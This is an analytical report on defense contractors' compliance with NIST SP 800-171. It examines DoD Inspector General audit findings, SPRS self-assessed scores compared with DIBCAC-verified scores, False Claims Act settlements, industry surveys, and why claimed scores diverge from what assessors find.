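| No scans for vulnerabilities | 2 | Periodic scans |
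| Vulnerabilities left open too long | 6 | Timely fixes, or a plan of action |
| CUI unprotected on removable media | 6 | Control over the use of such media |
| Session or logon locks too lax | 8 | Both kinds of lock, but no set limits |
| Activity logs not produced or reviewed | 3 | Records that allow monitoring of unauthorized activity |
| Access rights not matched to duties | 3 | Access for authorized users only |
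| Weak physical security | 2 | Limits on access to facilities, and monitoring |
| No oversight of an outside network provider | 1 | Monitoring and control at the network boundary |
| Security incidents not tracked | 1 | Documentation and tracking of incidents |

The audit gives two figures for the first row. Its summary and table of weaknesses count seven contractors without full multifactor authentication, but its text describes the problem at all nine. According to a footnote, the auditors left Contractors A and G out of the count because both had required only a password when the audit began but added a second factor while it was under way. Nine is the better number for judging what contractors had done on their own before the audit.

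Some of the nine contractors were much closer to compliance than others. Contractor D relied on passwords alone, while Contractor I had recorded the missing multifactor authentication in a plan of action and had set it up on 95% of its workstations by February 2019. That could count as implementing the requirement under the department's lenient definition.

The other widespread failure was leaving known software flaws unfixed. Contractors A and D did not scan their own networks for them, although Contractor A's parent company ran scans every night and sent it a list of patches to install. Six others scanned but missed their own deadlines for fixing flaws. Contractor J's policy allowed 48 hours to fix a serious flaw, but five flaws remained unfixed between August and December 2018. At Contractor G, a scan in July 2018 found 638 vulnerabilities, and 432 were still there in September, including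 370 rated critical or high. Contractor B had not fixed a flaw for which a solution had been available since 2011.

A contractor that cannot fix a flaw promptly is supposed to put it in a plan of action. Contractor F told the auditors that it had too many flaws to track, and Contractor G said keeping a full list would take too much effort. Because these companies had not planned any fixes, they could not rely on the department's tolerance for planned ones. Of the seven contractors whose scans the auditors compared, only Contractor I had managed its vulnerabilities on time.

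The results for nine companies do not establish a failure rate for the industry, and the auditors did not claim one. The sample was nonstatistical, and it favored companies with many contracts because they had more chances to be drawn first. The nine companies that remained from the draw held 3,374 contracts in total. The list did not include companies that worked only as subcontractors.

Even so, the result on multifactor authentication is hard to attribute to chance. If half of all contractors had it on every workstation, the chance of picking eight in a row that did not would be 1 in 256 in a simple random draw. The auditors' draw was not that simple, so the figure is only an illustration, but it suggests that the problem was common among the larger contractors that held CUI.

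### Three contractors

Contractor D worked for the Army Corps of Engineers. Its system administrator told the auditors that multifactor authentication caused financial hardship for small businesses and was not standard among them, but said the company would have it by June 2019.

Cost does not explain all the problems the auditors found there. The company kept no visitor log, which would have cost almost nothing, and it did not use a tool it had installed that could produce activity reports. Workstations locked only after an hour of inactivity because employees had complained about typing their passwords too often. Staff could copy CUI to any removable device, and the company did not enforce encryption because, according to the administrator, the information was not "sensitive enough".

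Contractor F, which worked for U.S. Transportation Command, required multifactor authentication when people connected remotely, but not when they worked inside its buildings. A company official said the company had strong physical security, so it did not consider multifactor authentication necessary for its network.

Locked doors keep strangers away from the keyboards but don't stop attacks over the internet. The auditors found an unpatched flaw on Contractor F's network that could have let someone run commands remotely and weaken its defenses against malicious software. The company began a small trial of multifactor authentication in January 2019. When Transportation Command followed up in June, Contractor F had taken no further action on the flaw or on multifactor authentication.

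The incident at Contractor C involved classified information, which is subject to stricter rules than CUI. In November 2016, an employee wrote a monthly status report for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and classified material ended up on the company's internal network, a commercial cloud service and a webmail server, none of which was approved for it. The agency investigated that month and concluded the problem was contained. It relied on the contractor to notify the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees the cleanup of such spills, but the contractor did not.

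The classified material stayed unprotected on the cloud service and the webmail server for almost two years. The contractor began to deal with it in September 2018, after the auditors followed up. The case shows how long a problem can last when an agency assumes that a contractor will fix it, but it is not evidence about compliance with NIST SP 800-171.

### Where the auditors went beyond the standard

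Some of the audit's counts overstate how often contractors broke the rules that applied to them, most clearly the count for passwords. The department requires at least 15 characters on its own systems, and the auditors applied the same minimum to contractors. NIST SP 800-171 sets no minimum, and the auditors acknowledged that the 15-character rule did not apply to contractors. Seven contractors failed the password check, including Contractor I, which used 12-character passwords. These were the same seven companies that still lacked full multifactor authentication, so the password finding did not add any contractors to the list of those with failings.

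The finding on locks has a similar weakness. The department's systems lock after 15 minutes of inactivity or three failed logons, but NIST SP 800-171 lets contractors set their own limits. The audit's summary reports lax settings at eight contractors. But in the text, the auditors accepted that five of them had met the intent of the standard on failed logons, because they had assessed the risks before choosing a limit. The auditors asked for follow-up on locks only at companies A, D, G and H.

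Contractor A had the clearest problem because it never locked an account, however many wrong passwords someone entered. Contractor H allowed three attempts and then three more every 25 minutes, or about 170 a day. The auditors objected that this gave an attacker unlimited guesses, but at that rate an attacker would make very little progress through the more than 6 quadrillion possible eight-character passwords the auditors mentioned.

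The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended that the department's chief information officer extend the stricter password and lock rules to contractors. The principal deputy chief information officer refused. He argued that those rules were for national security systems. He also said that federal regulation barred agencies from adding their own requirements for CUI, so that everyone would follow the same standard. The auditors replied that the regulation allowed stricter controls for some information. Earlier in the audit, they had cited the chief information officer as saying that contractors should not have weaker password rules than the department's own users.

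Whoever was right about the regulation, the password finding and most of the lock finding rest on rules that nobody had applied to the contractors. These findings may be good security advice, but they don't show that contractors failed to do what they had promised.

The removable-media finding falls in between, because NIST SP 800-171 requires control over such media but leaves the method open to argument. Transportation Command defended Contractor F by citing department guidance from November 2018, under which a policy on allowable use, with monitoring, would be enough. The auditors accepted Contractor F's practice of scanning USB devices as meeting the intent of their recommendation.

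These disputes do not affect the findings on multifactor authentication and vulnerabilities. The standard explicitly requires multifactor authentication, and on vulnerabilities the auditors mostly held contractors to deadlines the contractors had set themselves.

### What the contracting offices had checked

The auditors also found that the contracting offices had put the DFARS clause in their contracts but had no process for checking, before or after award, whether contractors met NIST SP 800-171. The offices did not always know which contracts involved CUI.

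Their explanations varied. The Army Corps of Engineers representative responsible for Contractor D did not know the DFARS clause and had seen no need to ask for a system security plan. A Missile Defense Agency official believed Contractors H and I were fully compliant because they had written such plans. A lawyer for the Navy command that employed Contractor B thought the company's self-certification was sufficient oversight and that the Navy had no contractual right to look further. The Air Force and the Defense Contract Management Agency were waiting for guidance.

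It would be unfair to blame all of this on negligence, because contracting offices had no duty to verify compliance when the audit began, as the auditors conceded. In June 2017 the department told contractors at an industry meeting that it would not require on-site compliance checks, and in September 2017 it wrote in a memo that the clause did not oblige the government to monitor contractors. New guidance in November 2018 encouraged on-site assessments but did not require them.

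Contractor H was slow to fix a security problem even after auditors had found it. In May 2017, they found that it used only passwords to protect a network with CUI. In November 2018, it still had not finished installing multifactor authentication, because its staff had to set up each of 200 workstations by hand. It also still had no oversight of the outside company that protected its network perimeter, and only 18 of its more than 200 devices were producing activity reports.

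Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents to the DoD Cyber Crime Center. These included intrusions and data theft, but also stolen laptops and accidental disclosures. The auditors did not trace any of them to a particular missing control. The total is a poor measure of how often attackers succeeded, because a company can report only what it notices, and three of the nine audited companies were not properly producing or reviewing activity logs.

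### The 2022 audit of research contractors

The second large audit covered companies and academic institutions that carry out military research. The DoD Inspector General chose 15 of 15,187 research contracts, again without a statistical sample, and assessed ten contractors between January and October 2021. The Inspector General excluded the other five contracts because they had ended, the contractor did not handle CUI, or a recent audit had already covered the contractor. Because of the pandemic, the auditors held site visits online and watched staff demonstrate the controls.

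Among the ten contractors, the auditors found that:

- five had no automated controls to protect CUI on removable media;
- four did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords;
- four did not disable accounts after long periods of inactivity;
- three did not deal with vulnerabilities in a timely way;
- two did not encrypt CUI on workstations;
- two had weak physical security;
- one did not monitor its network traffic or scan fully for viruses;
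- one had no incident response plan.

Four of ten contractors failed on multifactor authentication in the 2022 audit, compared with nine of nine in the audit three years earlier. Contractors may well have improved, but the two audits covered different kinds of contractor, and both groups are too small to measure a trend. The failures also differed in seriousness. Contractor F (the 2022 audit reused the letters for different companies) required a second factor but let users log back in with only a password for 72 hours. The administrator called this an oversight and corrected it during the audit.

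Contractor F had also switched off its firewall's traffic logs and alerts. Its network administrator explained that only a few people worked on the project and that he trusted them. But an outsider could still have stolen one of their passwords, and without alerts the administrator would have been less likely to notice. The contractor had turned on alerts for unusual activity by the time the auditors checked again.

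Officials also disputed some of these findings. The inspector general of the Naval Sea Systems Command argued that technical controls on removable media were not mandatory, because NIST SP 800-171 says organizations "can" use them. The office that oversees defense research objected that encryption was only one way to protect stored CUI. The auditors answered that written policies do not stop someone determined to ignore them. That is a sensible point about security, but the officials had the stronger argument about what the standard requires for removable media.

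All ten contractors had assessed themselves against NIST SP 800-171, and the department had not verified the results for eight of them. Five had scores above a level that is blacked out in the published report, yet the auditors found problems at all five. The auditors concluded that self-assessment was not an effective way to determine compliance.

These five cases only modestly support that conclusion. At two contractors, the sole finding was the disputed one on removable media, and at a third, the sole finding was on physical security. A company can miss one requirement, report it, and still have a high score. The findings at the other two, Contractors F and I, are more troubling. Contractor I scanned for vulnerabilities only when staff thought it necessary, and it had not fixed a flaw even though a fix had been available since 2017.

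### Recurring weaknesses and unfinished repairs

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) compared findings from five of the office's audits, published between 2018 and 2023, which together covered 29 contractors. Three of those audits are described above. The other two were a 2020 audit of the department's artificial intelligence data and technology, which assessed two contractors, and a 2023 audit of its CUI program, which assessed three.

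Three kinds of weakness each appeared in four of the five audits: a lack of multifactor authentication or strong passwords, unprotected removable media, and vulnerabilities that contractors had not found or fixed in time. Poor activity logs, lax locks and weak physical security each appeared in three. In all five, the auditors found that contracting officials had no process for verifying compliance.

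The repetition is good evidence that the 2019 findings were not a fluke. Some of it arose because the auditors tested only controls they considered especially critical, rather than all 110 requirements, and some because three of the contractors appeared in more than one audit.

The special report also drew on five Justice Department-led investigations of contractors suspected of misrepresenting their security. All five contractors had failed to find or fix vulnerabilities in time. Because they were already under suspicion, their failures don't show how ordinary contractors behave.

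On 1 October 2023, 24 recommendations from these audits were still open. The DoD Office of Inspector General described them as 21% of the 116 recommendations it had made on contractors' cybersecurity weaknesses, but that percentage is unreliable because the two counts are inconsistent. The 2023 audit of the CUI program accounts for 14 of the 24 open recommendations but only one of the 116.

Most of those 14 were about marking CUI and training people to handle it. They had been open for only four months. Some were requests for the department to provide better tools and templates for marking documents, and small contractors were still complaining to Congress about this in November 2026.

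Three more recommendations came from the 2022 audit. The Navy and the defense research office were to confirm that three contractors had fixed specific weaknesses, including missing multifactor authentication at two and unpatched vulnerabilities at the third.

The remaining seven dated from 2019 and had been open for 1,531 days. Two were the disputed rules on passwords and locks. The other five asked the department's contracting policy office to make contracting offices track which contractors held CUI, check their compliance before and during the contract, and take action against those that did not comply. The list no longer included any of the 2019 recommendations about an individual contractor's network.

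## Claimed scores against verified scores

The Inspector General's auditors counted missing controls, but they seldom had a precise claim from the contractor to compare with the count. Since November 2020, contractors have had to rate their own compliance with a number, the SPRS score, and government assessors calculate theirs by the same method. If a company claims 110 and assessors arrive at 16, the claim was 94 points above the assessed score.

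### How the score works

The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) sets out the scoring method. Every company starts at 110, one point for each requirement in the standard. For each requirement it does not meet, it loses 5 points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of controlled unclassified information (CUI), 3 if the effect would be specific and confined, and 1 if the effect would be limited or indirect.

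| Points lost | Number of requirements | Most a company can lose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | 210 | Limiting access to authorized users |
| 3 | 14 | 42 | Encrypting CUI on mobile devices |
| 1 | 51 | 51 | Locking the screen after a period of inactivity |
| 3 or 5 | 2 | 10 | Multifactor authentication; validated encryption |
| No value | 1 | 0 | Having a system security plan |
| **Total** | **110** | **313** | |

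Subtracting 313 from 110 gives -203, the bottom of the scale.

Multifactor authentication and encryption are the only requirements that earn partial credit. A company loses 3 points if only its remote users and administrators have a second login factor, and 5 if nobody has one. It loses 3 points if it encrypts CUI with a product that has not passed testing under FIPS 140, the federal encryption standard, and 5 if it does not encrypt CUI at all. For full credit, the software or hardware itself has to pass the test, even if it uses a well-regarded algorithm.

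The system security plan has no point value because assessors cannot produce a score without one. If a company has no plan, they record that they could not complete the assessment and that the company is not complying with the DFARS clause. A company that has a plan but meets none of the other requirements would score -203.

The department set the weights itself, since NIST does not rank its requirements, and some of them are debatable. A company loses 5 points for failing to make its staff aware of security risks, the same as for having no second login factor, but only 1 point for failing to protect the confidentiality of stored CUI. Among the weaknesses the Inspector General's audits found, uncontrolled removable media would take 5 points off a company's score, and a missing limit on failed logons would take off 1.

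Suppose a machine shop claims a score of 110. Assessors find that only its administrators and remote users have a second login factor (3 points off) and that its encryption is unvalidated (3 points off). They also find ten 5-point, six 3-point and twenty 1-point requirements unmet, for deductions of 50, 18 and 20 points. The deductions total 94, so the verified score is 16.

One of the six 3-point failures is nearly certain, because companies must have a plan of action for every unmet requirement, and a company that believes it has no gaps will not have written any.

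The shop fully meets 72 of the 110 requirements, or 65%, despite scoring only 16 out of 110. Anyone who reads the score as a percentage will think the shop's security is worse than it is. Another company could score 16 with as few as 20 unmet requirements, if nearly all were worth 5 points, or as many as 64, if most were minor. SPRS shows department staff the total but not the individual deductions, so they cannot tell these companies apart.

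### How one network can get two scores

Apart from the two exceptions, the method gives no credit for unfinished work. In the department's example, assessors count multifactor authentication as not implemented even though the company has rolled it out to 75% of its users and has a plan of action for the rest.

This is much stricter than the department's definition of compliance with the contract clause, under which a contractor could substitute a plan of action for a missing control. The machine shop could have been compliant in that sense if it had written down its other 37 gaps and the dates for closing them. It would then have scored 19 instead of 16, because it had lost 3 points for the missing plans of action, but it still could not truthfully have claimed 110.

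Some gaps do not lower a company's score. If a control was working and then failed, and the company is fixing it under a plan of action, the method treats it as implemented. A control might fail this way when a software patch invalidates the federal approval of an encryption product. The method also allows permanent exceptions for equipment that cannot support a control, such as specialized manufacturing machinery, if the company describes them in its system security plan.

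These allowances are reasonable, but in a Basic assessment an employee of the contractor decides when they apply. Contractor I in the 2019 audit had multifactor authentication on 95% of its workstations and a plan for the rest. It could arguably have claimed full marks if the remaining workstations had a technical problem that it discovered during the rollout, but it would have lost at least 3 points if it just had not reached them yet.

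Assessors also break each requirement into smaller parts. The CMMC regulation uses the same point values at Level 2. Under its online text, the eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a requirement is unmet if the company fails any one of its applicable objectives. Evidence must be final, so a draft policy does not count. An IT manager who asks herself whether the company controls access to its network will probably say yes, but an assessor asks for proof of each element and marks the requirement unmet if one is missing.

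A score also covers only the system the security plan describes, and a company with several plans can have several scores. A contractor could truthfully post 110 for a small, well-run network while storing CUI on another network that the plan left out.

### What DIBCAC has reported

DIBCAC is best placed to know how far contractors' scores drop when checked, and its staff intended to measure this from the start. Mason and Salmon's list of tasks after each visit included analyzing the gap between the company's self-assessment and the final result. They suggested that the center could later use these comparisons to describe the whole industry, for instance in fiscal year 2021.

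Their briefing gives counts of assessments but no such measurement. By 12 June 2020, the center had completed 53 of the 110 assessments it planned for fiscal year 2020, in addition to the 16 pilot assessments. A note beside these figures mentions 31 Medium assessments. If those were among the 53, more than half of the 53 consisted mainly of reviewing documents and talking to staff.

The briefing does not give the share of companies that met all 110 requirements or the average fall in scores. DCMA's official page, *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, describes the center's duties but publishes no results. The official material therefore shows which findings were common, but not how frequent they were or how much they lowered scores.

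Mason and Salmon ranked the five most common findings:

1. incomplete multifactor authentication;
2. encryption without federal validation, for data in transit and in storage;
3. system security plans that were poorly written or lacked detail;
4. poor separation between parts of the network;
5. weak configuration management, including no enforced policy against employees installing their own software.

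Multifactor authentication was also among the most frequent failures in the Inspector General's audits, which covered companies selected differently. This makes it more likely that the weakness was common among contractors and not limited to one group.

But the problems on the list cannot explain very large falls in score. A badly written plan does not in itself lower the score, and one unmet requirement under each of the other four headings would lower it by at most 20 points, so a company could have all five problems and still score 90.

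Jacob Hill, cybersecurity director at the company Summit Seven, gave the best-known estimate of the typical drop from claimed to verified score in a July 2026 interview for GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next*. He said contractors report a high score and DIBCAC then tells them they were "probably 100, 150 points less" than they thought. A 100-point drop means at least 20 unmet requirements, and a 150-point drop means at least 30.

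Hill's estimate is testimony, and he did not say how many assessments he had in mind or how he knew their results. He was also arguing that the department should keep outside assessment. The estimate was about contractors that had claimed high scores. It may well be right for some of them, but it should not be applied to companies that report low scores.

### Which companies DIBCAC examines

Even a published average would describe only the companies DIBCAC chose. The briefing covers 69 assessments, about one for every 2,900 of the roughly 200,000 companies GAO counts in the defense industry. Many of those companies hold no CUI, so the share of relevant companies assessed was higher, but still very small.

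The way the department selects contractors for assessment could make contractors overall look less secure than they are. The department expected to assess companies about every three years, but more or less often depending on the importance and risk of their programs. If officials send assessors where they already suspect trouble, the results will overrepresent poorly secured networks.

The selection of companies for assessment could just as easily make contractors look better as worse. The department planned to use the method on its prime contractors and left them to examine their own subcontractors. In 2019, DCMA was told to pursue companies whose contracts it administered. A prime contractor on an important weapons program is more likely to have a security staff than a small supplier two tiers down. DIBCAC also assesses C3PAOs and companies seeking Level 3 certification. Both groups have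 prepared to pass, so combining their results with those of ordinary contractors would inflate the average.

The timing of an assessment also helps the contractor. Mason and Salmon's schedule gave companies thirty days' notice, long enough to write missing policies and turn on logging, though probably not to install a second login factor across a large network. Contractor H still hadn't finished installing one 18 months after auditors told it to. After a visit, the company has 14 business days to dispute findings or supply more evidence, and once it completes its plan of action, DIBCAC can reassess the requirements the plan covers and raise the score. The final score may therefore be higher than the network would have earned before the company received notice.

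The notice can change the claimed score too. A High assessment begins with the contractor doing a new Basic assessment and submitting the result. A company that expects assessors within weeks has good reason to score itself more carefully than it did before the notice. If DIBCAC compared its results with these new scores, it would find a smaller gap than with the scores contracting officers had been relying on.

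The public record is not enough to determine which of these effects is larger. To estimate the error across the industry, the department would need to pick companies at random from all those with a score in SPRS and compare the scores already on file with the results of High assessments.

### Companies with two scores

LOGZONE, a contractor in Huntsville, Alabama, is the clearest public example of a claimed score that the government checked. DefenseScoop (2026), citing the company's settlement with the Justice Department, reported that LOGZONE gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021. DIBCAC assessed it at -170 in February 2024, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*.

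The difference is 280 points out of a possible 313. A company that scores -170 must have failed at least 36 of the 42 five-point requirements and fully met at most 34 of the 110 requirements overall. A few strict readings of ambiguous requirements could not account for that many failures.

LOGZONE's network could have deteriorated in the 28 months between the assessments, but if the company met every requirement in 2021, it must have stopped meeting at least 76 of them by 2024. That is unlikely if, as the government alleges, LOGZONE had unmet requirements from May 2021, five months before it claimed a score of 110. A self-assessment lasts three years, so the perfect score was still valid for new awards when the assessors arrived.

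LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 without admitting liability. Both scores are on record, since the company submitted one and DIBCAC produced the other. The government alleged that the company knowingly billed the Navy under two contracts whose security requirements it had not met, but the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* states that the claims are allegations only and that there has been no determination of liability.

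The LOGZONE case grew out of the government's own assessment, as Shumaker pointed out, whereas most of the Justice Department's settlements over contractors' cybersecurity start with an insider. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) put the count at 11 of 17. Without DIBCAC's assessment, the claimed score of 110 might have stayed on file until it expired.

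The ILC settlement of November 2026 also involves scores, but they are hypothetical. According to Arnold & Porter, the unmet requirements would have produced scores of -59 and 21 if the companies had had the system security plans needed to calculate them. ILC Astrospace had posted no assessment, so it had no claimed score to compare. The government also alleged that outside consultants had told ILC that dozens of controls were missing. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that ILC settled without admitting liability and that its parent company said it had resolved the issues before the settlement.

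MORSE Corp, an aerospace engineering company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million over its Army and Air Force contracts. The case began with a whistleblower, who raised concerns in January 2023. According to SecurityWeek, the whistleblower claimed that MORSE had inflated its score, had not fully implemented the required controls, had no consolidated system security plan, and had used email services that did not meet the government's requirements.

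The size of a settlement is a poor guide to how wrong a score was. ILC paid more than 25 times as much as LOGZONE, although the scores attributed to it were not nearly as bad. Half of each settlement was restitution, which depends on the loss the government claims, not the number of points in dispute.

These cases also don't show how often contractors overstate their scores. The Justice Department pursues companies it has reason to suspect, and contractors whose scores were accurate don't appear in settlement announcements. The LOGZONE case does show that a company could keep a perfect score on file for more than two years before government assessors gave it a score near the bottom of the scale.

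### What contractors say about their own scores

Two surveys from the summer of 2026 seem to offer the industry-wide view that DIBCAC has not published. Companies that sell security products or services to contractors paid for both.

CyberSheath commissioned the larger survey from the polling firm Merrill Research, which questioned 302 contractors in May. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that the average SPRS score had risen from +33 to +51 in a year. The share of contractors extremely or very confident in the accuracy of their score fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026.

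An average of +51 means that these contractors admitted to gaps worth 59 points on average. The 2025 average was the survey's first positive one, so respondents had rated themselves even lower in earlier years. In contrast to the LOGZONE case, many contractors evidently tell the government, or at least a pollster, that they fall well short of the standard. They could do so and still be eligible for contracts because a Basic assessment has no passing score.

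In 2025, most survey respondents were confident that their scores were accurate, and the average score was only +33. A contractor can therefore trust its score while knowing that its network security is mediocre.

If the respondents were roughly a random sample, the fall in confidence is too large to be due to chance. With 302 respondents, chance would normally move a figure of 65% by no more than five or six points. The pause in CMMC cannot explain the fall either, because Merrill Research ran its survey two months before the pause. More likely, contractors were preparing for outside assessment and had started to read the requirements as an assessor would. A company that does this may fix some gaps, which raises its score, and also learn how much it had misunderstood, which lowers its confidence. But the survey does not test this explanation, and a change in who responded could produce the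 same pattern.

Kiteworks' *State of CMMC 2.0 Preparedness in the DIB* (2026) found that 96% of 273 respondents were confident their self-assessed score would hold up if reviewed today. Only 60% of those confident respondents had a current score in SPRS. The other 40%, about 105 organizations, were confident in a score that was out of date or that they had never submitted.

The surveys got different results partly because they asked different questions. CyberSheath's figure includes only respondents who were extremely or very confident, while Kiteworks reported everyone who was confident and may have included milder answers. In the CyberSheath survey, 1% of contractors considered themselves completely prepared for certification, which Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* also reported. In the Kiteworks survey, 88% described their self-assessment as "substantially or fully compliant".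 A contractor with a few unresolved gaps could honestly call itself substantially compliant but not completely prepared.

They also reached different people. Kiteworks' respondents are an odd cross-section of the US defense industry:

- 45% worked in information technology and cloud services, and only 16% in aerospace and defense manufacturing;
- 38% were in Europe;
- 64% said they had to meet Level 3, the strictest level;
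- about 5% had fewer than 250 employees.

This group includes almost none of the small machine shops at the center of the argument over CMMC. And 72% of the respondents were in charge of IT or security at their organizations, so they were judging work they were responsible for.

The survey's timing may also have affected the answers. Kiteworks ran it in the second half of July, after the LOGZONE settlement had shown what an inaccurate score could cost. Of its respondents, 84% were concerned about liability under the False Claims Act, and 92% had carried out some legal or compliance review since the suspension. Someone who has just discussed false claims with a lawyer may be reluctant to tell a survey company that they doubt the score on file. But some of these reviews may have given companies better grounds for confidence.

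Kiteworks warned against taking the 96% at face value and built its own compliance index from more specific questions. But the index is also self-reported, and parts of it have little to do with NIST SP 800-171. A company earns credit for committing at least $150,000 to compliance. It also earns credit for using a cloud platform approved under the government's FedRAMP program, though it may not need one if it keeps all its CUI on its own servers. Both sponsors benefit when contractors worry about their compliance, which is a reason to be careful with their interpretations of the data, though it doesn't prove the data is bad.

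Nobody examined a network or compared an answer with an assessor's findings in either survey, so none of the scores were verified. If every contractor in the CyberSheath survey had overstated its score by 50 points in both years, the average would still have risen by 18. The department is in a much better position to measure the error, because SPRS holds both contractors' self-assessments and DIBCAC's scores. It could publish the differences without naming the companies.

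## Whether the errors came from misreading, weak incentives or deceit

Even if the department published the gaps between claimed and verified scores, they would show the size of contractors' errors but not the cause. A company might have misunderstood the standard, had too little reason to get its score right, or lied, and the right remedy depends on which. The causes can also overlap, as when a manager misreads the standard because he knows nobody will check his answers and only skims it.

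### Misreading the standard

NIST SP 800-171 has 110 requirements, but its companion guide for assessors, NIST SP 800-171A, divides them into 320 assessment objectives. A company meets a requirement only if it meets every objective that applies. The requirement for multifactor authentication has four objectives. The company must identify its privileged accounts (those with administrator rights), and it must use a second login factor for logins to those accounts at the machine itself, for logins to them over the network, and for ordinary users' logins over the network.

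Small mistakes therefore add up. Suppose a company sincerely believes it meets every objective but is wrong about one in twenty, scattered at random. It would claim a score of 110 but fail about 15 requirements and, at average point values, lose about 43 points. To lose 100 points, it would have to be wrong about one objective in eight. LOGZONE's result of at least 76 unmet requirements would require errors on about one in three objectives, which is hard to explain as confusion. These figures are rough because they assume that every requirement has the same number of objectives.

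Some contractors misread the standard. *Reality Check* (Engel, 2019) describes assessments of about 50 contractors that Engel's cybersecurity firm, Sera-Brynn, carried out between December 2017 and February 2019. The standard requires contractors to control "mobile code", which means software such as scripts that a website sends to a visitor's computer to run, but many clients thought it meant mobile phones. Many also took "local" access to mean access from the office network, so they set up a second login factor only for remote users.

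On average, the companies had fully implemented 39% of the requirements, and none had implemented all of them. At least 80% of the companies fell short on the same 16 requirements. The table shows some of these, with the reasons Engel gave.

| Requirement | Companies falling short | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication | 91% | Cost, complexity and inconvenience |
| Testing the incident response plan | 91% | Companies put it off to deal with technical requirements |
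| Marking media that contain CUI | 91% | Government customers had not marked the CUI properly |
| Controlling mobile code | 87% | Companies did not understand it |
| Validated encryption | 83% | Companies chose "compliant" products that lacked validation, and worried about the load on their systems |
| Fixing flaws promptly | 80% | Companies did not scan for flaws, or still used systems such as Windows XP |

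Of the 16 failures, about six came mainly from uncertainty about what to do, eight from a lack of money, tools or effort, and two from both. Another reader might sort a few of them differently, but misreading clearly explains a substantial share of the failures, though not all of them.

Engel thought her figures were probably optimistic because her clients were already worried about the clause and had hired an assessor. Her firm sold assessments. She counted missing controls rather than false claims, so her figures could include companies that knew about their gaps and reported them accurately in their scores.

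Some companies had not read the rules. *Implementing Cybersecurity in DoD Supply Chains* (Melnyk, Peters and colleagues, 2018) reported a 2017 survey of members of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group. Only 99 of 166 respondents had read the DFARS clause, and 79 of 173 had not read NIST SP 800-171. Eighty percent of respondents had supplied the Defense Department for at least ten years.

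The survey cannot show how many companies were still unfamiliar with the rules when they began posting scores in 2020, because it took place before the deadline and a respondent who hadn't read the clause may have had a colleague who had. Failing to read a clause is also different from misunderstanding it. If a company signs a contract without reading its security terms, giving it a reason to read them would help more than clarifying the wording.

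### Mistakes about what to protect

A company can understand all the requirements and still apply them to the wrong systems. It has to decide which computers and other equipment handle CUI, and describe that boundary in its system security plan. A machine shop might include its engineers' computers but forget that the person who prepares quotes saves drawings on an ordinary laptop, or that a backup service copies those drawings every night. Its score would then not cover the laptop or the backups.

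Lawyers at Steptoe noted in *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) that an accurate boundary helps an assessment cover all the systems that need protection. An accurate boundary is difficult to draw, but a narrow one is also cheaper, so a company with little fear of inspection has less reason to look for systems it left out.

Companies can make a similar mistake with cloud services. The provider secures its data center and patches its servers, but the customer still decides who gets an account and which devices can connect. A company that credits itself for all of these controls because its provider has a security certificate will overstate its score. Engel warned that companies whose staff could reach a cloud service from anywhere had few effective ways to keep personal devices out.

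The provider also has to meet the government's FedRAMP Moderate standard or an equivalent, and Engel found that many of the services in use did not. According to Legal 500, the government similarly alleged that ILC stored engineering and manufacturing documents with an outside provider from February 2023 to October 2024 without ensuring that the provider met the required standard. Arnold & Porter reported that a whistleblower claimed ILC used ordinary Office 365 for email instead of GCC High, a version for government work.

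The government has made the boundary harder to draw by marking CUI badly. The National Archives lists more than 100 types of CUI. Federal News Network's *CMMC review* (2026) reported that several audits, including one by the Inspector General in 2026, had found pervasive failures to mark CUI properly. The SBA's Office of Advocacy told the CMMC task force that the department had sometimes treated even publicly available information as CUI.

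The same office said that contractors unsure what counts as CUI usually put everything inside the boundary. This raises their costs but should not inflate their scores, because an assessor has more places to find a gap in a larger network. Unmarked CUI is more likely to cause a false score, since a company that receives an unmarked drawing may not know to protect it. The department and its prime contractors have to solve this problem by labeling the information correctly, because more inspections of contractors would not.

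### Whether anyone was likely to check

The formal rules set no passing score, so they gave a company with 110 points little advantage over one with 20. But a program office could insist on all 110 requirements, and a prime contractor choosing between two similar suppliers had reason to prefer the one with the higher score. A company that honestly reported a low score could therefore lose work.

The cost of meeting the standard also discouraged full compliance. Melnyk and colleagues reported that some suppliers feared rivals who ignored the rules could underbid them. Companies in the early stages of implementation also underestimated its cost by as much as a factor of ten. Most respondents saw the clause as a condition of doing business with the department. The white paper said this attitude encouraged companies to spend just enough to appear compliant.

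Estimating the chance of a government check requires some guesswork, because DIBCAC does not regularly publish an annual count of its assessments. Manufacturing Technology Insights' *DCMA Contributes to Cybersecurity Through DIBCAC* put DIBCAC's capacity at more than 100 assessments a year from October 2019. The department's 2020 plan was higher, at 310 Medium and High assessments a year.

The number of companies in scope is also uncertain. The Department of Defense's *Information Collection Requirement; Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2024), a notice on the paperwork the assessment rules require, estimated that 11,686 respondents would submit assessment information each year. A self-assessment lasts three years, so if each company reports once in that time, this suggests a total of about 35,000 companies. The table divides the number of assessments by this estimate and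 by two other possible totals.

| Companies in scope | Yearly chance with 100 assessments | Yearly chance with 310 assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 11,686, if the same companies report every year | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| 35,000, if each reports once in three years | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 200,000, the whole defense industry | 0.05% | 0.16% |

The middle row is the most reasonable estimate, and it puts the annual chance of an assessment between 1 in 350 and 1 in 113. At the lower rate, a company would have less than a 1% chance of being assessed over three years. If it saved $500,000 by neglecting its security, the expected penalty would exceed the saving only if being caught cost it nearly $60 million, more than four times what ILC paid.

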